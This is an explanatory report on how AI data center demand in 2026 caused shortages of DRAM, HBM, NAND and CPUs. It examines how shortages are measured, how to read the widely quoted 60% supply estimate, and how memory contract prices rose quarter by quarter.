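# The April 2026 chip shortages: how AI data centers strained the supply of memory, processors and packaging

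## What an AI server needs and how chip shortages are measured

In April 2026, market researchers, trade newspapers and chip companies described shortages at several points of the chip supply chain at once and attributed nearly all of them to spending on data centers for artificial intelligence. A Nikkei Asia report summarized by Chee (2026) said memory makers expected to meet only about 60% of demand for DRAM, the fast working memory of computers and phones, by the end of 2027. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *CPU shortage more acute than memory; industry awaits Intel 18A yield improvement* that some laptop processors had become impossible to buy at any price. In *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026), the research firm TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from nearly 20% to about 13% because parts were arriving late.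 Sellers profited from the shortages. The Korea Times (2026) reported that SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, kept 72% of its first-quarter sales as operating profit, compared with 58% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### The parts of a server

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. A general server does its main computing on a central processing unit (CPU), the same kind of all-purpose processor that runs a laptop. An AI server also has CPUs, but it does most of its work on chips that multiply large tables of numbers extremely fast, because training or running an AI model consists mostly of this multiplication. These chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

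The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized AI system from the American chip designer NVIDIA, has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, according to the company. LPDDR5X is a low-power DRAM that phones and thin laptops also use. In total, the system has as much working memory as about 4,600 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

NVIDIA and AMD design AI chips for sale, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own. All six have their chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always TSMC.

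A fast GPU would spend much of its time waiting if it had to fetch all its data from ordinary memory modules. Designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips mounted right beside the GPU. Each GPU in the NVIDIA rack has about 288 gigabytes of HBM. All other DRAM, whether in servers, PCs or phones, is called conventional DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate both kinds. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies is an emerging contender in DRAM, and Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond are smaller players, according to Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*. Much of the trouble of 2026 arises because the same companies make both kinds, and production capacity used for HBM cannot also make memory for phones.

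For long-term storage, servers use solid-state drives built from NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also make NAND, as does Japan's Kioxia.

The CPU in an AI rack supports the AI chips by scheduling work, routing data and running the control software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. NVIDIA designs the CPUs in its own racks, but Intel and AMD dominate the wider server CPU market. Intel's share fell from over 90% in 2019 to about 60% in 2025, while AMD's rose from around 5% to more than 20%, according to UBS figures in RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. Intel runs its own factories, but AMD relies on TSMC, so its CPUs compete with AI chips for production lines.

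An AI server also contains power management chips, which convert the incoming current to the exact voltages each component needs, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets technicians monitor and restart the machine remotely. Specialist firms such as Infineon in Germany (power) and Aspeed in Taiwan (BMCs) sell these chips, which factories make with older processes. They cost very little compared with a GPU, but a server cannot ship without them.

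Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta assemble AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), which forecasts shipments of more than two million this year. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast that AI servers would make up 17% of all server shipments in 2026. But servers with GPUs brought in more than half of server vendors' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $87.4 billion of $166.3 billion, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). A parts supplier that cannot fill every order therefore has a reason to fill those for AI servers first.

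AI servers also rely on general servers. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* explains that when a model answers a user's question, general servers handle some of the computing and storage before and after the model runs. AI spending therefore raises demand for general servers even as it takes parts away from them.

### From wafer to server

Chips are made on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Over a period of months, machines in a factory called a fab build up circuits on the wafer layer by layer, forming many copies of the same chip, each called a die. The yield is the share of dies that work. A fab with poor yields can run day and night and still produce few working chips, which is part of Intel's difficulty in 2026.

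A bare die is fragile and has no usable connections, so it goes to testing and packaging, where a second set of machines encloses it and adds electrical contacts. This step is unusually hard for AI chips because the GPU and its HBM have to sit on a shared base. TSMC's method for this is CoWoS. Finished memory chips go onto modules and processors go onto circuit boards, and both then go to the assemblers.

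The slowest stage of production limits how fast every later stage can go. Zhao Haijun, co-CEO of the Chinese foundry SMIC, told Nikkei Asia that a phone maker with too little memory cannot ship its phones, even if it has the processors and every other part.

Adding a fab takes years. A company has to construct a building with clean rooms that keep out dust and vibration, install hundreds of machines, some available from only one supplier in the world, and run test wafers until the yield is high enough for commercial production. Chee noted that the large memory makers were all working on new fabs in April 2026, but expected to open them that year or in 2027 and to reach full production some time later. Chip designers also cannot easily switch foundries in the meantime. Most companies settle a chip's design one to three years ahead, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply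 Chain Arms Race* (2026), and a design for one foundry's process needs extensive rework before another foundry can make it.

### Measuring a shortage

Nobody can observe a shortage directly. Analysts use several stand-ins for it, and each can mislead.

The simplest measure of a shortage is the lead time, the wait between ordering a component and receiving it. TrendForce's *Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March* (2026) cites Nikkei sources who said that average CPU lead times had risen from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve. An average can hide much longer waits. Intel, for example, had already warned Chinese customers that server CPUs could take up to six months to arrive, people with knowledge of the delays told Reuters in the report that RTÉ carried. Lead times also stop being useful when supply is tightest. One of DIGITIMES's sources called them meaningless for Intel's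 scarcest laptop chips because waiting did not guarantee a delivery.

Memory has two main prices. The contract price is what makers and large buyers agree on for a set volume over a coming period. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, estimates in its *FAQ* that only 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, mostly through companies that assemble memory modules. The estimate is a few years old, but the spot market's small size explains why spot prices fluctuate much more than contract prices and tend to rise above them when supply runs short.

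Spot and contract prices can even move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) recorded that spot prices rose by 24% on average in July 2019 while the contract price of a common memory module fell from $28.50 to $25.50; the spot market was too small to use up the makers' unsold stock. Shop prices can also give the false impression that a shortage is ending. Memory kits for consumers got cheaper in the United States and China in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, but at the end of that month TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 58–63% in the second quarter.

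The industry counts bit shipments, the amount of memory sold in bits regardless of the number of chips, to separate quantity from price. Revenue is bits shipped times the average price per bit. If a maker ships 5% more bits at a 60% higher price, its revenue rises by 68% (1.05 × 1.60 = 1.68), mostly because of the higher price. Something similar was happening in the spring of 2026, when TrendForce expected growth in conventional DRAM shipments to stay constrained while prices rose sharply.

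The easiest measure to quote is supply as a share of demand, or the gap between the two. The research firm Omdia estimated in late 2025 that the gap for NAND flash would exceed 10% in 2026, up from less than 2% in 2025, Nikkei Asia reported. Supply is fairly easy to count, but demand is much harder because it means what customers would have bought had there been enough, which depends on the price. A phone maker may want much less memory at triple last year's price, for example. Orders are also a poor guide to demand. Miin Wu, who runs the Taiwanese memory maker Macronix, told Nikkei Asia that some customers place orders with several suppliers at once when supply gets tight. Adding up those orders counts the same chip two or three times. A figure such as 60% is therefore best taken as a rough indication of scale.

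### Where the figures come from

TrendForce, based in Taiwan, supplies most of the memory prices in the news. It asks PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they sold. Because those prices are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average, according to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*. It has better evidence for spot prices because it runs its own trading department and can see actual transactions. Its contract survey leaves out special deals with strategic customers, DRAMeXchange states, so the largest cloud providers may be paying prices quite different from the published average.

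IDC tracks servers, PCs and phones each quarter by units and vendor revenue. Counterpoint Research follows phones and chip manufacturing, and its *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) covers rising prices for the smaller 8-inch wafers on which many power chips are made. Gartner forecasts full-year figures, and in April it predicted that DRAM prices would rise by 125% in 2026 (Gartner, 2026). All three firms sell research to the companies whose markets they measure, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying data.

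Reporters at DIGITIMES and Nikkei Asia talk to people at component suppliers, distributors and assemblers, usually without naming them. These sources often know of a shortage months before it appears in company accounts. They also have products to sell, and a distributor who tells a reporter that stocks are running out gives customers a reason to order immediately.

Companies sometimes confirm press reports. After Nikkei reported that Intel and AMD were raising CPU prices, Intel vice president David Feng confirmed that the company was updating its quotes to PC makers, according to Yang's *Intel confirms CPU price rises amid supply constraints, raising global hardware costs*. Other claims can't be checked. DIGITIMES reported that the three big memory makers had already committed all their 2027 output, but it named neither its sources nor the buyers, as *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory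 Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity* points out.

Claims can also change when other outlets repeat them. Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes the original Nikkei sentence, which is about DRAM production. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applies the 60% figure to demand for HBM, which is only one part of the DRAM market. TrendForce's name can mislead too, because its news desk works independently of its researchers and often repeats other newspapers' reports. TrendForce published the CPU lead times above, but they came from Nikkei's unnamed sources, not from a TrendForce survey.

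### Before 2026

Memory has long swung between shortage and glut. During the pandemic, electronics companies and carmakers built up large stocks of chips, then stopped buying in 2022 and began using them up. Prices collapsed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut output, and Nanya went on to lose money for more than ten quarters in a row. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Prices Projected to Increase 13–18% in 1Q24* (2024) reported that in January 2024 manufacturers still thought they had to keep the cuts in place, although contract prices were heading for a rise of 13–18% in one quarter.

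HBM was the only product selling well, and from 2024 the makers moved more and more of their production to it. They had a clear incentive, because in mid-2025 the HBM3e generation still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. HBM also needs more wafer area per bit, so each shift toward it cut conventional memory output by more bits than it added in HBM.

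Demand then jumped. Nikkei Asia reported that Morgan Stanley estimated the major cloud providers would raise their spending on AI servers from $285 billion in 2024 to $468 billion in 2025 and $621 billion in 2026. Cloud providers' orders for solid-state drives rose sharply around the end of August 2025. In October OpenAI signed a deal for 900,000 wafers of memory a month, and PC makers began turning up at SK Hynix's headquarters to plead for supplies. By about November the spot price of a standard DDR5 part had risen 316% in a year. The price of older DDR4 had risen 840%, and it cost more than DDR5 because makers were phasing it out while many devices still needed it. Conventional memory became so scarce that TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM3e in 2026.

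An executive at a Japanese component supplier compared late 2025 with the pandemic, telling Nikkei Asia, "Even if you have the money, you can't get the supplies." The pandemic shortage had different causes. Between 2020 and 2023, lockdowns, factory fires and a drought in Taiwan disrupted production just as people working from home bought more computers, and carmakers that had canceled chip orders had to wait behind other buyers. In late 2025, memory fabs were running at or near full capacity, and their owners were choosing to serve data centers first. The pandemic shortage also set off a rush to build capacity that led to the glut of 2022. Simon Woo, who heads Korea research at BofA Securities, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers were expanding "very carefully" this time and raising prices when ordinary memory ran short.

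## The estimate that memory makers would meet 60% of DRAM demand

Around April 18, 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were expanding DRAM production too slowly to end the shortage by the end of 2027. Other outlets summarized the article over the next few days, and most led with the estimate that the makers would meet only about 60% of demand. The growth rates in the same article imply a much smaller shortfall than the 40% this estimate suggests.

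### What Nikkei Asia reported

The headlines came from a sentence, reproduced by Wccftech, saying that the top American and South Korean suppliers were raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand." iClarified took this to mean that planned increases in output would cover about 60% of demand, in *Global Memory Shortage to Hit Smartphones and Macs Until 2027* (2026), posted on April 18. A day later, Chee (2026) described 60% as the level the makers expected to reach by the end of 2027, in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*. *RAM Shortage Expected to Continue Into Next Year or Later* described an existing 40% gap, and Maruccia applied the estimate to HBM alone.

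According to Counterpoint Research figures also cited in the article, output would have to grow by 12% a year through 2027 to end the shortage, but the makers' plans came to only 7.5% a year. The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Supply Expected to Meet Only 60% of Demand Through Next Year*, from April 22, gives these rates less precisely, as more than 12% and in the 7% range.

The accounts also differ on what is growing. Wccftech refers to production, while iClarified and Wallstreetcn's *Memory Crisis Deepens* (2026) refer to capacity. Capacity usually means the number of wafers a fab can process in a month. Production in bits can grow faster, because newer processes with smaller memory cells fit more bits on each wafer.

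### When the new fabs open

Memory makers were still holding back output at the start of 2024, so few new fabs were far along when demand jumped in late 2025. The dates below for Samsung and SK Hynix come from accounts of Nikkei Asia's report. Micron gave most of its dates on its March investor call, transcribed in AlphaStreet's *Micron Technology, Inc Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The Hiroshima date comes from EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*, from November 28, and the New York date from Tom's Hardware.

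| Maker and site | Timetable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (South Korea) | Already open by April 2026 | Maruccia |
| SK Hynix, Yongin (South Korea) | Construction complete in February 2027, three months early | Chee |
| Samsung, fourth Pyeongtaek fab (South Korea) | Construction complete in 2026, mass production in 2027 or later | Chee |
| Samsung, fifth Pyeongtaek fab | In operation in 2028 or later | Chee |
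| Micron, first Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 | AlphaStreet |
| Micron, Tongluo (Taiwan) | Meaningful shipments from fiscal 2028, which starts around September 2027 | AlphaStreet |
| Micron, new Hiroshima fab (Japan) | Equipment moves in during the second half of 2028 | EconoTimes |
| Micron, New York | Production around 2030 | Tom's Hardware |

Cheongju is the only site on the list that could add much in 2026. *RAM Shortage Expected to Continue Into Next Year or Later* calls it the only major source of HBM for the rest of the year, which can't be right because Micron began shipping its newest generation, HBM4, in volume in the first quarter. Nikkei Asia probably meant that Cheongju was the only major *new* source.

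A finished building also needs time to become a working fab. Micron bought the Tongluo site, which already had a fab, from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. The sale closed in March 2026, but Micron did not expect meaningful shipments for about 18 months. If Yongin took equally long after its completion in February 2027, it would contribute little before the second half of 2028. iClarified's summary gives a somewhat earlier timeline, with much of the industry's extra output arriving in the second half of 2027 or later.

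Samsung's fourth Pyeongtaek fab could be the largest early addition to memory capacity, but much of its output may go to HBM. Korean press reports collected in Borecraft's blog post *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026) give a target of 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month by the first quarter of 2027. Even all of that output would cover only 11–13% of OpenAI's deal for 900,000 wafers a month.

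The makers expanded their plans after April. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, announced a plan on June 2 to double the group's wafer capacity within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Double Wafer Capacity in 5 Years*. That requires growth of about 15% a year, more than the 12% that Counterpoint thought necessary. But Chey also said that a new fab takes at least three years, so any fab begun after the announcement cannot produce chips before mid-2029.

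### What the 60% can mean

The "about 60%" figure appears to come from dividing 7.5 by 12, which gives 62.5%. If so, the makers were planning about 60% of the *growth* they needed. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits Nikkei Asia's wording, which was about the pace of expansion.

If supply and demand were equal at the start of 2026, and demand then grew by 12% a year while supply grew by 7.5%, supply would fall 8% short of demand after two years, whereas meeting only 60% of demand would mean a 40% shortfall. Demand would be 1.12² = 1.254 times its starting level and supply would be 1.075² = 1.156 times, so supply would be 92% of demand (1.156 ÷ 1.254).

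If supply grew by 7.5% a year and still covered only 60% of demand at the end of 2027, demand would have to be 1.93 times the initial supply (1.156 ÷ 0.6). Makers would need to expand by about 39% a year to catch up, far more than the 12% that Counterpoint claims would end the shortage. The 60% figure, read literally, therefore contradicts Counterpoint's claim.

The literal reading could still work if the market started out of balance, as it plainly did, since memory prices were already climbing steeply by the end of 2025. If supply covered only 65% of demand at the start of 2026, and demand grew by 12% a year, coverage would fall to 60% by the end of 2027. But then 12% growth in supply would only hold coverage at 65%, whereas iClarified, Chee and Maruccia all described it as the rate that would close the gap.

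Nikkei Asia's sentence was about American and South Korean suppliers, who have roughly 90% of the DRAM market, according to iClarified. If those suppliers alone met 60% of demand and others made the remaining 10% of the industry's output, total supply would be about 67% of demand, not counting any faster expansion in China.

At NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose on March 16, Chey had separately estimated that wafer supply was more than 20% behind demand, The Edge Singapore reported. Chey expected the shortfall to stay above 20% through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. That puts supply at a little under 80% of demand. Chey blamed "a lack of wafer capacity" and said that adding more would take at least four to five years, The Korea Times (2026) reported, so the bottleneck was almost certainly in the fabs. Evertiq's *SK Group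 chairman* (2026) refers to a shortage of semiconductor wafers, which could also be read as a shortage of the blank silicon discs that fabs buy. Chey's figure is for wafers and may not apply exactly to bits.

Micron's statements about its own orders come closest to a literal 60%. In December 2025 the company expected to meet half to two-thirds of demand from its key customers, Tom's Hardware reported. Almost a year later Kota Nosaka, president of Micron Memory Japan, said customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes. The share of demand Micron met had apparently fallen, or at least not risen, although the first statement was about key customers and the second about customers generally.

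True coverage was probably below 92%, since that figure wrongly assumes supply and demand started in balance, and above 50%, since that one takes customers' requests at face value. Chey's figure of just under 80% lies between them, but Chey heads a group that profits when buyers fear a long shortage. On this evidence, the 60% estimate is believable as a statement about growth but rather shaky as a forecast of how much memory buyers will lack.

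### Why HBM reduces the supply of other memory

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as the DRAM in a laptop. But a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of DDR5, according to a Tom's Hardware estimate that Borecraft cites. The industry calls this multiple the trade ratio.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the die. An ordinary DRAM chip sends data over 4 to 16 lines, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048, which run vertically through holes in the silicon. The holes, and the circuits that drive so many lines, take up room that could have held memory cells. Each die is therefore larger for the number of bits it stores, and fewer fit on a wafer.

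Stacking adds to the cost because one bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack, while a failed die in ordinary DRAM wastes only that die. Micron's HBM4 for the Vera Rubin system has 12 layers of 3 gigabytes each, and the company has sent customers samples of a 16-layer version. If each layer were added correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work (0.99¹²), and about 85% of 16-layer stacks.

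These losses multiply. If an HBM wafer held half as many bits as a DDR5 wafer, and a third of those bits were lost in stacking and testing, each usable bit would need three times the wafer area (1 ÷ (1/2 × 2/3) = 3). The split between the two losses is illustrative, since makers keep their yields confidential.

Suppose a maker processes 100 wafers a month, all for conventional DRAM, and gets one unit of memory from each. If it moves 10 wafers to HBM, the other 90 still yield 90 units, but the 10 HBM wafers yield only about 3.3, for a total of 93.3. The maker still processes 100 wafers a month, but its total output in bits falls by almost 7% and its conventional DRAM output by 10%.

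New capacity may not make up for this. If the maker adds 7.5% to its wafers, in line with Counterpoint's figure, it has 107.5. After 10 go to HBM, 97.5 remain for conventional DRAM, still fewer than at the start. Chee expected the makers to favor HBM in their new plants too, which would leave even less of the growth for phones and PCs.

At the three-to-one ratio, the wafers for the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack could have produced about 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. The rack also contains 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, so in total it displaces the memory of nearly 7,300 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. That is about 55% more laptops than the rack's own memory could equip.

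In its quarter to the end of February, Micron shipped more bits of both DRAM and NAND than in the previous quarter, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. But shipments fell at the unit that sells to phone and PC makers and at the unit that sells to carmakers and industrial customers. Micron expected data centers to account for more than half of the industry's DRAM and NAND demand for the first time in 2026.

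Besides HBM, AI servers also use a lot of conventional DRAM alongside their CPUs, which adds to the shortage. Webull reported that Counterpoint expected this demand to push conventional DRAM prices higher still. Phone makers therefore lose supply both when a fab moves wafers to HBM and when data centers buy the conventional DRAM that the fab still makes.

The shift of wafer capacity toward AI may not be permanent, though IDC (2025) called it a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation." If DDR5 earns more than HBM3e in 2026, as TrendForce expected, memory makers have a reason to move some wafers back to conventional DRAM. In the example above, each wafer moved back would add about two-thirds of a unit to total supply. The number of wafers they can move depends on what they have already promised to AI customers.

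### How fast output grew in 2026

In March, Micron expected the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in 2026, slightly more than it had previously forecast. That is about three times Counterpoint's 7.5% and well above the 12% that was supposed to end the shortage. If both companies were measuring growth in bits, the shortage should have been easing fast by the end of the year. Nosaka's statement in November makes such rapid easing very hard to believe.

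The most likely explanation is that Counterpoint was counting wafers. If wafer capacity grew by 7.5% and bits by 22%, the average wafer yielded about 13% more bits than the year before (1.22 ÷ 1.075 = 1.135). That is plausible because the makers were moving to denser processes. Micron expected its newest one, 1-gamma, to supply most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026.

On this reading, Counterpoint's 12% growth in wafers would mean about 27% growth in bits. The shortfall after two years would still be 8%, because the extra bits per wafer raise planned and required output by the same percentage.

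Denser processes may help less in future. Micron told investors that each move to a new process was adding fewer bits per wafer, and that the trade ratio for HBM was rising. At a ratio of four, moving 10 wafers out of 100 to HBM would leave 92.5 units of memory, compared with 93.3 at a ratio of three. The difference is small for one maker in one month, but it increases as HBM production grows, and Micron also listed that growth among the limits on supply.

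Micron's figure is a forecast from March, and totals for the full year will not be available until 2027. In late October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. Total production was very unlikely to fall that far, because demand was strong and new lines were starting up. Han also wrote that the makers were restricting shipments, so the sources may have meant deliveries to buyers without long-term contracts. In that case, total output in bits could still have grown by 20% or more over the year.

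### Duplicate orders and stockpiling

Every estimate of the gap depends on demand, which buyers have good reasons to exaggerate. Some place the same order with several suppliers, as Miin Wu of Macronix described, but padding an order makes sense even with one supplier. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it requests will ask for 200. It then gets the 100 it needed, but the supplier records that it met only 50% of demand.

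Padded orders could in principle explain Micron's 50% figure entirely, with no real shortage, but milder padding is more plausible. If customers asked for 25% more than they needed, a maker that filled 50% of requests would meet 62.5% of real needs.

Stockpiling also inflates demand, because buyers order now what they will use later. Wallstreetcn described PC makers as in "panic purchasing mode" in April and said data center customers were ordering their annual quotas in advance. Similar stockpiling during the pandemic led to the price collapse of 2022.

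The best evidence against a repeat is the contracts that buyers have signed since. By September, long-term agreements covered about 70% of capacity at Samsung and SK Hynix and around 60% at Micron, according to supply chain sources cited in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026). The makers were also extending the agreements from three years to five. In October, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reported that the customers included major AI companies and cloud providers. Smaller suppliers such as SanDisk and Nanya were seeking similar deals by August, according to *Memory semiconductor shortage triggers rush for 'long-term contracts'* (Money Today, 2026).

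A buyer can place the same quarterly order with three suppliers and cancel two, but doing that with binding five-year contracts is far riskier. Micron said in March that its new agreements, unlike its earlier long-term ones, contained specific commitments over several years, and that it had just signed the first five-year one. By November, some of its contracts ran into 2030 and 2031, EconoTimes reported. The company had sold about 75% of its 2027 capacity by then, which appears to conflict with DIGITIMES's report that all three big makers had already committed their entire 2027 output.

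But the contracts only partly answer the objection. They are good evidence that large customers want the memory the makers can produce, but much weaker evidence of how much more those customers would buy. If supply covered 60% of demand, buyers would want two-thirds more memory than the makers could sell them, which contracts for existing capacity can't establish. The contracts also leave roughly 30–40% of capacity uncommitted at the big three, and the buyers who compete for it, including many smaller device makers, have the strongest reasons to place duplicate orders.

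Falling device production is another sign that the shortage is real. Micron warned in March that PC and smartphone sales could drop by a low double-digit percentage in 2026, partly because of limited memory supply. Companies with plenty of spare memory would have little reason to build fewer devices. But high prices can also reduce sales, so a drop would not show whether buyers couldn't get chips or found them too expensive. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* attributes the shortage to a lasting rise in the amount of memory that data centers need, rather than only to temporary swings in inventories. Counting the memory in customers' warehouses would be a direct test, but companies generally report the total value of their inventories without listing memory separately.

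AI companies can order too much memory even when they place each order only once and intend to pay for it, because they are buying for data centers that they expect to fill with paying customers years later. In July, Euronext carried a report of speculation that AI investment was nearing a turning point, partly because of news that Meta was looking to sell excess computing capacity. Industry executives and analysts replied that memory supply still lagged demand. Both views could be right, since a company can have idle AI chips this year and still be short of memory for the data centers it plans to open next year.

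## How memory contract prices rose in 2026

Large buyers paid roughly three times as much for conventional DRAM in the middle of 2026 as at the end of 2025, and they were on course to pay about four times as much by December. Nobody knows exactly how big the shortfall behind this rise was, but even a small shortfall can multiply memory prices.

### How makers and buyers agree on a price

A negotiation starts with the buyer telling a memory maker how much it wants, usually for the next quarter or year. The maker then decides how much to allocate. In a shortage, the maker has to judge how much the buyer actually needs. According to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), makers were dividing up their capacity this way.

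The maker then quotes a price and settles with its most important customers first, using those deals as a baseline for the rest. In the spring of 2026, cloud providers were more willing than before to accept increases, and other customers followed to protect their allocations, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). A PC maker that held out for a lower price risked losing its memory supply to a data center.

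Price talks often run well into the quarter they cover. In mid-May, phone makers still had no final prices for April to June, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Samsung wanted one steep increase, while SK Hynix's first quotes were milder and pointed to a series of smaller increases. TrendForce expected both companies to finish negotiating in late May.

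Early forecasts can be badly wrong because so much depends on late bargaining. In October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. In early January, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast an increase of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce raised that forecast to 90–95% in February, and the actual increase was 93–98%.

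### Why a small shortfall moves the price so far

In *Forecast*, Gartner's Pant (2026) put the undersupply of DRAM in 2026 at 6.3% and the price rise at 125%, so a small shortage would more than double the price.

Suppose buyers want 100 units of memory at the old price and makers have 93.7. The price has to rise until buyers give up 6.3 units. Cloud providers have a strong reason not to give up any, because a rack of GPUs earns nothing without memory, and paying double for the memory can cost less than leaving the rack idle. Gartner expected servers to take 38% of all DRAM bits in 2026. If server buyers gave up nothing, the makers of phones, PCs and other products would get about 10% less memory than they wanted (6.3 ÷ 62).

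Phone and laptop makers can't easily cut back on memory. Every device needs some, so a manufacturer has to redesign the product to use less, charge more for it or build fewer. Memory prices therefore rise a long way before enough manufacturers take one of these steps. Gartner expected high prices to reduce demand for memory in phones and PCs by 7%.

The doubled prices could not quickly bring out more supply, as they would in most markets, because new cleanrooms take years to build. TrendForce expected memory makers to get most of their extra output in 2026 from denser processes, with only small gains in the number of wafers. Some makers converted NAND lines to DRAM, which was earning more. This slightly eased the DRAM shortage but worsened the NAND shortage.

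There is a limit to what cloud providers will pay for memory. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of their capital spending in 2026, and that this spending was expected to grow by 98% that year. On those figures, they would spend about 93% as much on memory in 2026 as they spent on all capital investment in 2025 (0.47 × 1.98). Some cloud providers and server makers were already replacing memory modules of 96 or 128 gigabytes with modules of 32 or 64, partly to control costs and partly to match the processors they could get, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

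### The rise quarter by quarter

Most of the figures below are TrendForce forecasts. The second-quarter forecasts come from its survey at the end of March, and the second-half figures come from a TrendForce release that Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) summarized in October. Each percentage is a change from the previous quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | Status |
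|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up 93–98% | Up 55–60% | DRAM: outcome. NAND: forecast |
| Second | Up 58–63% | Up 70–75% | Forecasts |
| Third | Up 13–18% | Up 13–18% | Estimates made as the quarter ended |
| Fourth | Up 10–15% | Up 15–20% | Forecasts |

Evertiq printed the third-quarter range for NAND as "18~13%", presumably 13–18% reversed. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) had forecast 10–15%.

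Because each quarter's increase compounds on the last, conventional DRAM would finish 2026 at 3.8 to 4.4 times its price in the last quarter of 2025 (the low end is 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10). Using TrendForce's February forecast for the first quarter instead of the actual increase gives a range of 3.7 to 4.3 times. NAND would finish the year at 3.4 to 4.0 times its price in the last quarter of 2025. Conventional DRAM had already risen by 45–50% in late 2025, so its price by the end of 2026 would be 5.5 to 6.6 times its price in summer 2025.

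Contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then rose another 24–36% in the second half of the year. TrendForce said the increases slowed mainly because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford and contracts with the largest customers had begun to cap prices. It expected still smaller increases in 2027.

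The price of the benchmark PC DRAM chip reached $27.50 in October 2026. A whole memory module, with several chips on it, cost about that much in July 2019.

### Checking the figures against sales

The makers' revenue, which depends on both prices and bits sold, can be used to check the forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 58–63%. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* attributes the revenue increase mainly to prices and describes the growth in shipments as modest. If shipments grew by 3–5%, the average price of all DRAM rose by 52–55%. HBM prices rose less than conventional DRAM prices, so the increase for conventional DRAM must have been somewhat above that average, and the forecast looks about right.

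TrendForce's price estimate fits the revenue figures less well in the third quarter. Revenue rose by 24.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), but TrendForce had estimated that the price of all DRAM, including HBM, would rise by only 8–13%. Shipments would have had to grow by 10–15% in three months to make up the difference, and TrendForce had again expected modest growth. It seems more likely that buyers paid more than TrendForce had estimated, that makers sold a more expensive mix of products, or both.

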